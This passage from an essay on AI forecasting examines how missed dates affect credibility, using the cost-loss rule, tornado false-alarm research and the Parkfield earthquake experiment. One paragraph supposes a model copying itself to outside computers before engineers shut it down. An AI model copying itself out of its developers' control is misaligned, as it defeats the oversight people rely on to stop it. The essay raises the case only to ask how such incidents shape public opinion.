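This defence is sometimes correct. The broad forecaster, who gave 2027 only a 20% chance, can fairly say after a miss that the event was always more likely to come later, and 75% is still high. The defence is stronger if the forecaster published the later probabilities beforehand, since anybody can claim afterwards to have had a wide range in mind. Outside evidence can also support it. If AI had passed most of the expected milestones by the end of 2027, only somewhat late, it would be reasonable to think the forecaster understood the process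 but misjudged its speed.

A narrow forecaster who gave 80% by 2027 may still be right that the event will come, but has to accept the drop to 50% and the loss of trust that goes with it. Moving the date while keeping the old confidence is worse. If somebody announces every three years that there is an 80% chance of AGI in the next three, and each forecast is sound, the chance of five misses in a row is about one in 3,000. After those 15 years, listeners should think that the forecaster's method is broken, even if AGI arrives in the sixteenth.

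A claim becomes untestable when no date or observation would count against it. "AGI is coming, but nobody can say when" is compatible with any number of uneventful years. It may be true, and a government might be wise to prepare for it, but its supporters can't cite the passing years as evidence. Vague wording has the same effect. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on the context.

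Sceptics can misuse the timing defence too. A critic who has been predicting since 2023 that AI progress is about to stall can always say the stall is merely late. LeCompte's review notes that experts made such excuses for themselves but would not accept them from rivals.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend that opposing camps make "reputational bets", agreeing in advance which results would make each of them less confident, and by how much. They also favour forecasting tournaments, in which everyone puts probabilities on the same questions and the organisers score the answers. They suspect that people make more careful claims when they expect someone to check them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a collaboration between 22 forecasters and experts from rival camps, who disagreed about the danger from AI over the next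 century. Reputational bets work best on questions that can be settled within a few years. They are less useful for a catastrophe that may be decades away, and a bet on human extinction could not be settled if extinction happened.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Another excuse on Tetlock's list is that the forecast was wrong but, given the stakes, it was the right mistake to make. Whether that is true depends on what the precaution cost and what it might have prevented. Economists and meteorologists weigh the two with the cost-loss rule. If a precaution costs C and would avoid a loss L that has probability p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, so the precaution is worth taking when p is greater than C/L.

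Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who each give up an hour's work at $10 an hour lose $60. A wolf that eats three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The villagers should therefore run to the hill whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and they should expect that as many as 90% of the alarms could be false. The villagers in the fable gave up after two or three. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational they were. (This is generous to him, since in the original he was lying.)

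Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, applies the same reasoning to warnings about AI. If a disaster would be 100 times as bad as a false alarm, she argues, preventing it is worth up to 99 false alarms. She thinks people who see real risks keep quiet because others treat a single unfulfilled warning as shameful. Advocates accept this standard when they rush to deny that anyone in AI safety ever raised a false alarm. Grace doesn't want to excuse every alarmist, so she proposes keeping detailed records of people's predictions and scoring them.

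It takes many results to identify a bad forecaster when the warnings are about small probabilities. If a listener starts out thinking it equally likely that a forecaster's 1% warnings are accurate or that the true chance is one in 10,000, then after 99 warnings and no disaster the listener should still give a 27% chance that the warnings are accurate. Nobody will collect 99 separate results about the arrival of superintelligence, so scoring has to rely on smaller predictions, such as those about benchmark results and accidents, and on the assumption that someone who is good at those is also good at predicting when superintelligence will arrive.

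*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* describes a more basic problem. The boy honestly reports a 5% chance of a wolf. When none appears, the villagers treat his forecast as a claim that there was one and decide he was wrong. At the prices in the earlier example, they should have stayed at home, since a 5% chance of losing $600 is an expected loss of $30 and the run costs $60. But that would have been a decision about their own costs, and the boy's forecast could still have been accurate.

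Suppose a safety measure has a one-time cost of $1 billion and would prevent a disaster costing $100 billion. It is worth having if the chance of the disaster is above 1%. Suppose also that AI at the level of human experts, if it ever arrives, has a 5% chance of causing that disaster. By the rule, the missed date lowers the chance of disaster from 4% to 3.75% under the broad forecast, and from 4.5% to 2.5% under the narrow one. All four figures are above 1%, so legislators who repealed the measure because 2027 was uneventful would be over-reacting. Anyone who made the subtraction mistake with the narrow forecast would put the chance of disaster at 0.5% and scrap a measure that was still worth two and a half times its cost.

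A measure costing $3 billion is worth having only if the chance is at least 3%. Before the missed date, the chance was high enough under both forecasts, but afterwards it is high enough only under the broad one. Someone who had relied on the narrow forecast should therefore support repeal, because keeping the measure would be an under-reaction to the missed date.

### An audience that stops listening

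Roulston and Smith drop the cost-loss rule's assumption that people act on every warning worth acting on. In their model, a smaller share of people respond to warnings as the share of false alarms rises, and the forecaster must choose how likely an event has to be before issuing a warning.

In the simplest version, precautions cost almost nothing and forecasts of every probability from 0 to 100% are equally common. The share of people who respond equals the warning threshold, so if the forecaster warns only when the probability is above 60%, then 60% of people respond. For a threshold w, the share of losses that warnings prevent is

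w × (1 − w²)

The share of losses prevented is the share of people who respond multiplied by the share of events that had a warning. With a threshold of 10%, the forecaster warns of 99% of events, but so few people respond that the warnings prevent only about 10% of losses. The best threshold is 1 divided by the square root of 3, or about 58%. A third of events then come without warning, but the warnings prevent 38% of losses. If people didn't lose attention, it would be best to warn them about everything, since the precautions are nearly free. The British weather service used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, and Roulston and Smith suggest that inattentive users might justify a threshold that high.

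This seems to support advocates who want to save their credibility for a clear emergency, but the result depends on strong assumptions. In the simple model, a threshold of 10% produces false alarms 45% of the time, which is enough to make nine people in ten stay put. Roulston and Smith did not measure any audience's tolerance for false alarms, and they say the real relationship is poorly understood. People also copy their neighbours, so a whole street may respond to or ignore a warning together.

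They then try a more flexible version, in which audiences can be more or less tolerant and confident forecasts can be rare. When a precaution costs 1% of the possible loss, the ordinary rule would set the threshold at 1%. If the audience is mildly intolerant and confident forecasts are common, the best threshold is about 30%, which cuts the expected cost by more than half. If the audience is very intolerant and confident forecasts are rare, a higher threshold saves less than 5%, because these people respond only when told that disaster is nearly certain, and the forecaster can rarely tell them that.

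AI catastrophe looks more like the second case, since few experts could ever say that one was 60% likely in the coming year. If the audience is also intolerant, advocates who waited for that much confidence would gain little and might never speak. The comparison is loose, because a weather service issues hundreds of warnings and can adjust its threshold as it learns, while people who warn about AI have only a handful of chances.

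Roulston and Smith prefer that forecasters publish the probability itself. A forecaster who says only "storm" or "no storm" has to guess how burdensome a precaution is for users and how many false alarms they will tolerate. Publishing "30%" leaves those judgements to each user and gives the forecaster no reason to distort the number. But the parable of the 5% wolf suggests that many people will treat 30% as a "yes" and complain when nothing happens.

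### Where the rule gives bad advice

The cost-loss rule is unreliable when the loss is enormous. If human extinction counts as a loss of a million trillion dollars, a one-in-a-billion chance of it would justify spending up to a billion dollars. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-trillion risk, so the answer depends on a number that someone has made up. The same reasoning also supports opposite policies, because a pause in AI development might prevent extinction or might delay a technology that would have prevented it. And since no missed forecast would push the probability below the threshold, the argument for the measure becomes as untestable as the bad version of the timing defence. The rule is more useful when the probability is at least a few per cent and has some evidence behind it. Many people who worry about AI give figures in that range, but someone who thinks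 the probability is one in a million has good reason not to be persuaded by the size of the loss alone.

A precaution that prevents only part of the damage needs a higher probability of disaster to justify it, because the loss in the formula is only the part it would prevent. If the $1 billion measure stopped a third of the damage, its threshold would be 3% instead of 1%, and a missed date under the narrow forecast would be enough to make it no longer worth adopting. If it stopped a tenth, the threshold would be 10%, and the measure would not have been worth adopting even before the miss. For most AI safety measures nobody knows this fraction, so advocates can be right about the danger and its date but wrong that the measure is worth adopting.

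Many measures also cost money every year. For these, the relevant figure is the chance that dropping the measure now would let a disaster happen in the coming year. Under the broad forecast, the chance that human-level AI arrives in 2028 is 2.5% after the miss. This example assumes that any disaster would come in the same year as the AI. With the same 5% chance of a disaster costing $100 billion, a measure that fully prevented it would be worth $125 million for that year. A programme costing $50 million a year would be worth funding, but one costing $1 billion a year would not, even though the one-off $1 billion measure was easily worth it.

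Costs can also grow while a measure stays in force. A limit on AI development becomes more expensive as the products it holds back become more valuable, or as rivals elsewhere catch up. Suppose the $50 million programme becomes 20% more expensive every year and human-level AI still does not arrive. The chance of arrival in the coming year rises slowly, as it did with the desk drawers, and so does the value of protection, but the cost rises faster. By 2034 the programme would cost $149 million and be worth $147 million.

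A gap of $2 million would be a poor reason to close the programme at once, because a government that dismissed its AI testers might need years to replace them. Waiting makes sense when a better forecast is due soon and the delay costs little. But if the costs kept rising at the same rate, a year later the gap would be about $28 million. It could then be sensible for a legislature to end the programme, even though the chance of a disaster in the coming year would be higher than in 2028.

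## Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Roulston and Smith assumed warning fatigue, or the cry-wolf effect, without measuring it. Other researchers have looked for it since the 1980s. Most of their evidence concerns tornadoes, because the US National Weather Service issues thousands of tornado warnings a year and about three in four are false alarms. Their findings conflict. False alarms probably make some people less responsive, but many people keep responding for far longer than the villagers in the fable did.

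### Laboratory experiments

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did the best-known early work, described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers they were about to get an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them with another. The second threat frightened them less, judging by their heart rate and other physical signs. Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, cites another of Breznitz's points, that people who act on a false alarm can feel foolish for having believed it and think their preparations were wasted.

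It is hard to know how far this applies outside a laboratory. Breznitz's volunteers depended on him for information, whereas someone who hears a tornado siren can look at the sky, turn on the television or call a neighbour. Less fear also doesn't necessarily mean less action, since a family that no longer fears sirens may still go to the basement out of habit.

In a later experiment, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had volunteers decide whether to salt a town's roads on a series of simulated nights, using advice that sometimes gave false alarms. Very frequent false alarms led to worse decisions, but slightly reducing their frequency had no significant effect on how often people followed the advice. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a modelling study of flood warnings, reviews such results and calls the existence of the cry-wolf effect still debatable.

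In an experiment for *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings*, a master's thesis (Fields, 2025), 347 people each saw three simulated tornado warnings and reported little warning fatigue. Those who reported more fatigue trusted forecasters more. Fatigue may not imply disbelief, since people who follow the weather closely may be both tired of warnings and convinced that forecasters know their job. But three simulated warnings can't reproduce the experience of living with sirens for ten years.

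### More deaths where more warnings are false

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for the effect using casualties from American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 rather than surveys. If people in some areas have stopped listening because most warnings there are false, tornadoes in those areas should kill more people than equally strong tornadoes elsewhere. Simmons and Sutter compared areas by their false alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that no tornado follows. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher, other things being equal. They got similar results whether they calculated the ratio over larger or smaller areas and over longer or shorter periods.

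Sutter and Simmons (2010) describe a similar analysis in more detail in *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes*. For each of almost 21,000 tornadoes, they calculated the share of warnings in the same state over the previous 12 months that had been false alarms. They controlled for the tornado's strength, the time of day, the proportion of mobile homes and many other factors. In this analysis, a false-alarm share 11.7 percentage points higher was associated with 10% more deaths and 9% more injuries. American tornadoes killed about 59 people a year between 1996 and 2006, so a 10% rise nationwide would mean about six more deaths a year.

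Simmons and Sutter used casualties to infer whether people took shelter, which nobody in this research observed. A few disasters have a large influence on the casualty figures. Only 347 of the tornadoes killed anyone, and 41 of them accounted for half of all the deaths. In the 2010 model, warnings issued more than 15 minutes ahead were associated with more deaths than no warning at all. Sutter and Simmons think this may be an anomaly caused by a handful of tornadoes that were exceptionally deadly despite early warnings. Such storms could also distort the false-alarm estimate, although that estimate holds up when the areas and periods change.

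Even if these figures are correct, they don't justify withholding warnings, because in the same model a warning six to ten minutes ahead was associated with 51% fewer deaths than no warning. Simmons and Sutter also concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by becoming quicker or slower to warn, since the harm from extra false alarms roughly equals the benefit from earlier warnings.

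### What people report doing

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports 804 telephone interviews about what people did in a real storm. The interviews took place between 2008 and 2010 with households in 17 places, within about a month of a tornado or tornado warning. People were less likely to have taken protective action in counties where a larger share of warnings over the past three years had been false. In the model, raising that share by ten percentage points cuts the odds of taking any action by about 18%. If 60% of people would otherwise have acted, about 55% would. The drop was steeper for taking shelter than for milder responses, such as looking for more information.

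Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about this result, with good reason. Everyone in a county had the same ratio, so the comparison is really between 17 places. The model did not include tornado strength, although the events ranged from warnings with no tornado to extremely violent tornadoes. The ratio also counted warnings from the year of the event, so a false warning would slightly raise the county's ratio and also give residents less reason to shelter, since there was no tornado to see. This could produce part of the pattern without any loss of trust. The response rate was only 11%, and two-thirds of those interviewed were women.

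Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, did not find this pattern in a larger sample. In the summer of 2016 they ran four online surveys with 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern states, where tornadoes are especially deadly, and used postcodes to match people to their county's tornado warnings over the previous five years. On average, about 88% of those warnings had been false, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where all of them had been. Neither the share of false warnings in a county nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted on a warning.

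This survey could have missed a small effect. A typical county had only 12 or 13 warnings in the five years, so even if forecasters were equally accurate everywhere, luck would give the ratios a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. The actual figure was about 14 points, so a good part of the difference between counties was noise. But an effect as large as the one Trainor and colleagues reported would probably still have shown up. Lim and colleagues also relied on people's memories of what they did, and some of those memories may have been old.

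About 58% of respondents agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 44% said they would be more critical of those warnings and 55% said they would look for more information before deciding what to do. Their main emotions after a false alarm were relief and gratitude, and they reported no more anger than during the warning itself. In explaining why they hadn't acted on a past warning, 1,341 people said they hadn't believed the storm was a threat, 868 said an earlier experience had suggested they were safe, and only 459 said they hadn't believed the alert was accurate.

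Lim and colleagues also asked people how common they thought false alarms were. The average guess was 39%, less than half the true figure. Those who guessed higher were slightly more likely to have taken action, with the odds rising by about 0.8% for each percentage point. People who thought the alerts were accurate were also more likely to have acted, which seems to contradict this. Perhaps people who take shelter every time are more likely to notice when nothing happens, because they have gone to the trouble of sheltering. Or some people may give higher numbers in answer to any question. Lim and colleagues call the result puzzling and don't claim to have explained it.

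Two other studies found that people who perceive more errors respond less to warnings. In Jauernic and Van den Broeke's (2017) study of Nebraska students, those who thought false alarms were more common were less likely to seek shelter. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) examined why this might happen. A 2013 conference abstract by the same group, with the same title, describes an internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions. People who thought the warning system made more mistakes trusted the Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less inclined to protect themselves in response to an imagined future warning. How accurate people thought the system was depended partly on what had actually happened in their area. The mistakes included both false alarms and tornadoes that arrived without a warning, so a forecaster can't protect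 people's trust just by warning less often.

### Evacuations and sirens

Evacuating for a hurricane is a much greater burden than sheltering from a tornado, so it should be a harder test of whether people still heed warnings after a false alarm. In 1996 officials told people on the South Carolina coast to evacuate for Hurricane Bertha in July and again for Hurricane Fran in September, and both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents for *Crying Wolf* (1998) and found that the earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people left the second time. This is good evidence that one unnecessary evacuation doesn't make people ignore the next order, but it doesn't show what would happen after five.

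*Behavioral Fatigue*, a 2020 review, also notes many reports from wildfires, hurricanes and mudslides of people who stopped evacuating after several false alarms and died as a result. The reports don't show how many of these people would have stayed without the false alarms. The review adds that evacuation fatigue may partly be real fatigue, because carrying out a survival plan is exhausting even for people who planned well. Someone can believe a warning and still be too tired to leave or unable to afford another motel.

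The clearest individual accounts come from places where everyone knows the alarm was false. In Carnation, Washington, a town downstream of a dam, the warning siren has gone off by mistake several times. One resident told Nautilus that if it sounded again, she would probably feel a rush of panic but then wait to find out whether it was real. This is one person's prediction about herself, but it describes a kind of fatigue that a survey could easily miss, because she would still be afraid but would lose time checking.

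### Why the results conflict

The studies used different measures both of false alarms and of people's response to them.

| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Where false alarms were more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | actual ratio | deaths and injuries | more of both |
| Trainor and colleagues | actual ratio | reported action in a recent storm | less action |
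| Trainor and colleagues | perceived frequency | reported action in a recent storm | no clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues | actual ratio | reported action after a past warning | no clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues | perceived frequency | reported action after a past warning | slightly more action |
| Ripberger and colleagues | perceived errors, including missed tornadoes | intended response to an imagined warning | less trust and a weaker response |

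Perceived and actual false alarm rates are almost unrelated. In surveys by Lim and colleagues, the correlation between them was about 0.01. In interviews by Trainor and colleagues, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at one or two on a scale of ten, although in most of the areas more than half of warnings were false alarms.

Geography helps to explain this. According to Sutter and Simmons, a typical county struck by tornadoes covers about 1,000 square miles and a typical tornado damages 0.3 square miles. Even when a warning for the whole county is correct, more than 99.9% of the county escapes damage. Since 2007 forecasters have drawn smaller warning areas around each storm, but nearly everyone inside them still sees nothing happen. The Weather Service also doesn't announce afterwards which warnings were false. So apart from what they see on the local news, residents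 have much the same experience where 60% of warnings are false as where 90% are.

People also disagree about what a false alarm is, so those who live through the same storm could count different numbers of them. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen. 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and some of them spoke of lies. About 7% thought of a siren test or a malfunction, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

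It is not obvious how an area's false alarm ratio could change residents' behaviour if they don't know it. Trainor and colleagues suggest that repeated false alarms may influence people who couldn't say how frequent they are. That is possible, but areas with many false alarms could also differ in other ways that affect casualties. Storms that are harder to forecast may also be harder for residents to see coming. The Southeast has a high false alarm ratio, but it also has many mobile homes and many tornadoes at night. Simmons and Sutter controlled for both, but they could not control for every difference between areas.

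Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that struck southern Georgia on one day in January 2017. The local forecast office issued more than 25 tornado warnings that day, and the survivors could have grown tired of them. They followed the threat closely and tried to respond, but many had nowhere safe to go. The tornadoes killed 16 people, 11 of them in two mobile home parks without storm shelters. Deaths like these are weak evidence of whether people ignored the warnings. However, the study could only include survivors who were willing to talk, and anyone who ignored the warnings may have been less likely to survive.

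Intentions are also a poor guide to behaviour. In *Measuring Tornado Warning Reception, Comprehension, and Response in the United States*, Ripberger, Krocak and colleagues (2019) reviewed earlier research and found that 75–90% of people say they will act on the next tornado warning. In studies of real warnings, between 43% and 79% said that they had. The figures for three warnings in Oklahoma City were 58%, 79% and 43%, which suggests that circumstances on the day matter a great deal. Someone who intends to take shelter may be asleep, driving or looking after a child when the warning comes.

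Studies of what people actually did deserve more weight than studies of what they say they would do, and they are consistent with false alarms having a real but limited effect. Simmons and Sutter's casualty figures are the best evidence for that effect. But in most studies of real warnings, roughly half or more of the people still took action, even though about three-quarters of American tornado warnings were false. Lim and colleagues conclude that a forecaster who is undecided about a tornado warning should issue it.

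### Close calls and lucky escapes

The official record counts a tornado warning as a false alarm even if a tornado touches down a mile outside the warned area or five minutes after the warning expires. In *False Alarms and Close Calls* (2007), Lindsey Barnes and colleagues criticised this all-or-nothing scoring and proposed a scale that would count some warnings as nearly right. They also argued that people may not lose confidence in a forecaster after a close call. People who see that a tornado has hit the next town are unlikely to think the warning was a mistake.

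A near miss can still make people careless, depending on why they think they escaped harm. A near miss is a dangerous event that happened, or almost did, without causing the harm it could have. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin asked people to imagine living in a house at risk from storms. Those who read that earlier storms had left the house undamaged were less likely to buy flood insurance. Near misses also made people less willing to evacuate, even when the researchers told them the probability of damage. The participants seem to have treated good luck as evidence that the house was strong.

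The same three researchers found the opposite reaction in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) when they made it obvious that disaster had almost happened. For example, homeowners who hear only that their house came through the last storm relax, while those who also hear that a tree fell just beside it take more precautions. The researchers found this pattern with hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and offshore oil drilling, and among people with different levels of experience. These were mostly choices about imagined situations, so the gap between intentions and behaviour applies here too.

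Mackie notes that the public often confuses near misses with false alarms. If a hurricane turns away at the last moment, a resident may think that the forecasters exaggerated, that the town is well protected or that it was lucky. Only the last is likely to make the resident more careful next time. Mackie therefore advises agencies to explain afterwards why the predicted disaster didn't happen. When people understand the reason for a false alarm, she writes, they are usually no less likely to respond to the next warning.

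### From tornado warnings to AI forecasts

Prominent forecasts that name a year for the arrival of superhuman AI are much rarer than tornado warnings, which residents of an average county in the surveys by Lim and colleagues heard two or three times a year. That should limit fatigue at first, because a single false alarm does less damage than a long series. But tornado forecasters are right about one time in four, and each success gives people a reason to keep listening. AI forecasters have few chances to win back trust after a prominent miss, and their smaller correct predictions, such as those about benchmark scores, attract much less attention. Making so few prominent forecasts would therefore probably hurt their credibility after three missed dates, even though it helps after one.

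Two differences between tornado warnings and AI forecasts make warning fatigue more likely for AI. First, the United States has more than 1,200 tornadoes a year, so a false warning may make people doubt the forecaster, but it won't make them doubt that tornadoes exist. Nobody has seen a catastrophe caused by superhuman AI, so after a missed date people could decide that the danger was never real. That would be far more damaging than deciding that one forecaster was bad at dates. Second, a false tornado warning affects only one area, while an AI forecast that missed its date would fail for the whole world at once.

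The cost of obeying a warning also matters. The average tornado warning in the figures used by Sutter and Simmons lasted 41 minutes, and they valued an hour of people's time at $12.89, so taking shelter costs about $9 per person. At that price, people can tolerate many false alarms. A pause in AI development could cost companies billions of dollars and delay useful products for everyone, so legislators would want more confidence that the danger was real, and a missed forecast date could destroy that confidence. Fatigue should be less of a danger to a government institute that tests AI models, because the institute requires nothing of most citizens.

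Tornado warnings come from a single public agency, and work by Ripberger and colleagues suggests that people respond partly because they trust that agency. AI forecasts come from company heads, academics, campaigners and bloggers who publicly contradict one another. A missed date should discredit only some of them, but listeners would have to remember who said what, and Toner doubts that they will. The lack of a trusted source probably makes fatigue worse.

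Listeners may also suspect the forecasters' motives. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019) uses game theory to study an authority that can order people to leave a building. Under some conditions, the authority's best strategy is to order an evacuation every time it detects a threat and sometimes when it doesn't. It does this when it has much more to lose from deaths than from a wasted day, and people who understand its incentives will take its orders less seriously. AI campaigners may likewise think a needless alarm is better than a missed disaster, and a company can use talk of imminent superintelligence to attract investors. A sceptical official can discount both groups' warnings because of these motives, whether or not their earlier forecasts were wrong.

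Officials should be less prone to warning fatigue than the public. A family has a few minutes to react to a siren, whereas a minister has months, a staff and the full forecast with its range of dates. Each tornado warning also needs a fresh response from everyone who hears it, while a safety law already in force doesn't need a new decision after every forecast. Officials also have to consider who would be blamed if they abolished a safeguard and a disaster followed. If they did stop listening, though, the consequences would be greater, because a few legislators can remove a protection for a whole country, while a homeowner who ignores a siren endangers one household. None of the tornado or hurricane studies measured how officials react to false alarms, so this part of the comparison has the least evidence.

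The biggest difference between tornado warnings and AI forecasts is probably that AI rules face organised opposition. No industry gains by persuading people to ignore the next tornado warning, and most residents never find out that a warning was officially false. AI companies and their allies can gain a great deal from weaker rules, and they can remind legislators of a failed prediction for years. White House officials have already cited GPT-5 in this way. The tornado surveys found that people greatly underestimate how often warnings are false, but that may not hold for AI, because opponents of the rules have a strong incentive to make people overestimate how often forecasters are wrong.

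People's reactions will also depend on what has happened by the forecast date. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*, a study of volcano warnings, notes that people lose patience fastest when they treat an alert as a yes-or-no prediction that keeps failing. But if 2027 ended with AI systems doing most of the work in AI laboratories and still needing some human researchers, *AI 2027* would look more like a close call, like a tornado that touches down a little late. The research by Barnes and colleagues suggests that people would forgive such a miss more easily than one in a year when AI hardly improved.

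An AI accident that causes little harm could push public opinion either way. Suppose a company finds one of its models copying itself to outside computers, and engineers shut it down before it does any damage. The company could present this as proof that its safeguards work. If the engineers found the copies only because one of them happened to look at an unusual electricity bill, the public ought to hear that too. Going by Dillon and Tinsley's results, hearing about the safeguards would make people more relaxed about AI, while hearing about the electricity bill would make them more cautious. Both accounts could be true but incomplete, so the public's reaction would depend partly on who investigated the accident and how much they published.

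People who warn about AI might respond to the risk of fatigue by issuing fewer warnings, but the Weather Service's experience shows that this can leave people unwarned about more real dangers. After a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, a survey found that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent, and forecasters began to pay more attention to false alarms. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the false alarm ratio fell from 73% in 2011 to 70% in 2015, a change that few residents could have noticed. Over the same period, the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about fell from 75% to 58%. A local emergency manager said that the missed tornadoes weren't all a cause for concern, because the weakest ones were the hardest to deal with. AI forecasters, however, can't assume that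 the dangers they fail to mention will be small.

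## What happened to measures built on dated predictions that failed

Tornado research shows how households react to a false alarm, but a law or research programme can outlast public belief in the forecast behind it. Governments have built expensive measures on predictions that failed, and some lasted for decades. Five cases are well documented: California's earthquake-monitoring network, Japan's earthquake law, preparations for an earthquake that a business consultant predicted in the American Midwest, mass vaccination against swine flu, and computer repairs before the year 2000.

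### The Parkfield earthquake

Parkfield is a tiny settlement on the San Andreas fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near it in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average every 22 years. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (1985), Bakun and Lindh, both seismologists at the US Geological Survey (USGS), forecast the next one for January 1988, give or take 5.2 years, with 95% confidence. The USGS describes the prediction as unusual for its precision and high confidence.

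The confidence came largely from leaving out one earthquake. The 1934 shock had arrived about ten years too early for the pattern, so Bakun and Lindh treated it as an exception that smaller shocks had set off, and fitted a line through the other five dates. They said in a footnote that the significance of the 95% interval was "extremely limited" because it depended on so few earthquakes. The public heard 95%, but the same footnote gave two lower estimates of the chance of an earthquake by spring 1993: 67% by one method, and 31% if earthquakes struck at random at the same average rate. *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (1993) pointed out a further mistake. The interval included dates before 1985, when everyone already knew that the earthquake hadn't happened by then. A correct calculation would have ended the interval in October 1991.

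The earthquake predicted for Parkfield had not come by the end of 1992. A miss had a 5% chance if earthquakes there followed a regular pattern and a 69% chance if they came at random, so someone who had thought the two equally plausible should then have been only about 7% confident in the pattern. But nobody had reason to doubt that Parkfield would have another earthquake eventually, since the fault was still accumulating strain.

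By then, because of the forecast, Parkfield had become the most thoroughly instrumented earthquake zone in the world. The USGS and the state of California had each put in $1 million to start, and scientists had installed more than 20 networks of instruments, including seismometers, borehole strain meters and a laser that measured tiny ground movements. They wanted to record the earthquake in detail and, if possible, warn of it shortly beforehand. The state also wanted to practise issuing warnings. Parkfield was a good place for that because, as LibreTexts' *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)* notes, a false alarm there would not have the social impact of one in San Francisco.

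In October 1992, a moderate earthquake at Parkfield triggered the highest level of alert, which meant a 37% chance of the predicted earthquake within 72 hours. State officials alerted local governments within an hour, and newspapers put the story on their front pages. The predicted earthquake did not come, and when the 72 hours were over, the agencies held a press conference to say so. The counties' own reports afterwards contained no substantial complaint, according to *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, 1993 and Beyond* (1993), by the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC), which had endorsed the 1985 prediction. The counties were partly assessing their own response, but the agencies had at least stated a probability for this false alarm and publicly announced when it was over.

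NEPEC had appointed a working group to review the experiment in mid-1992, a few months before the window closed. The group conceded that the model behind the forecast was too simple and that the forecasters should have allowed for the chance that it was wrong. It still recommended keeping the network, for reasons that didn't depend on the 1985 date. Most new estimates put the chance of the earthquake at about 10% a year, higher than anyone had proposed for any other specific place. The instruments had also recorded years of normal behaviour, which would be valuable for comparison once the earthquake came.

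Closing the network would have saved very little. The USGS spent $1.4 million a year on Parkfield, but most of that went to scientists it would have employed anyway. The working group calculated that a complete shutdown would save less than $200,000 of that spending, plus about $400,000 in outside grants. Together, these savings were just over 1% of the national earthquake programme's budget.

The USGS was also under heavy pressure to move its effort to places with more taxpayers, such as the Hayward fault near San Francisco. The working group answered that nobody yet knew which instruments, if any, could detect an approaching earthquake, and that Parkfield was one of very few places where scientists knew roughly where the rupture would begin. It asked the USGS to treat the experiment as a long-term commitment, with regular outside reviews. It regretted the narrow window, which had led people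 to expect a quick result and then to believe that the experiment had "failed". Most of these reviewers worked on earthquakes and were reporting to a council that had backed the forecast, so they were probably sympathetic. But at $600,000 a year, the experiment was cheap enough to convince less sympathetic reviewers too.

The Parkfield network survived, although parts of it wore out. Shortly before the summer of 2002, Langbein of the USGS reported in *Earthquake Research at Parkfield* that only five of eight borehole instruments of one type still worked and that most of the meters measuring slow slip along the fault were near the end of their working lives. Langbein warned that if upgrades were neglected further, scientists could lose the long record that made Parkfield attractive to new partners. One of those partners was the National Science Foundation, which was planning a borehole four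 kilometres deep into the fault.

The magnitude 6.0 earthquake struck on 28 September 2004 and injured nobody. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, called it the best-recorded earthquake in the world to date. They said so many instruments were in place because of the old optimism that the earthquake could be predicted. If the 10% estimate was right, the chance of waiting that long after 1992 was about three in ten, so even this delay was not very surprising.

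The instruments found no sign that the 2004 Parkfield earthquake was coming, so the hope of a short-term warning failed. The 1985 forecast by Bakun and Lindh also failed, and not only because the earthquake came late. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that the earthquake differed in character from the one predicted and that one of that size was likely enough by chance. The network was still worth keeping, even though the forecast behind it was wrong about more than the date.

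### Japan's Tokai law

In 1976 Katsuhiko Ishibashi, a young seismologist at the University of Tokyo, warned that a great earthquake could hit the Tokai region, on the coast southwest of Tokyo. According to Kawada's *Major quakes force self-reflection on direction of research*, Ishibashi said it wouldn't be strange if the earthquake struck within the next several years. He gave no probability or final date. Two years later parliament passed the Large-Scale Earthquake Countermeasures Act, which relied on the much bolder assumption that scientists would be able to tell when the earthquake was coming.

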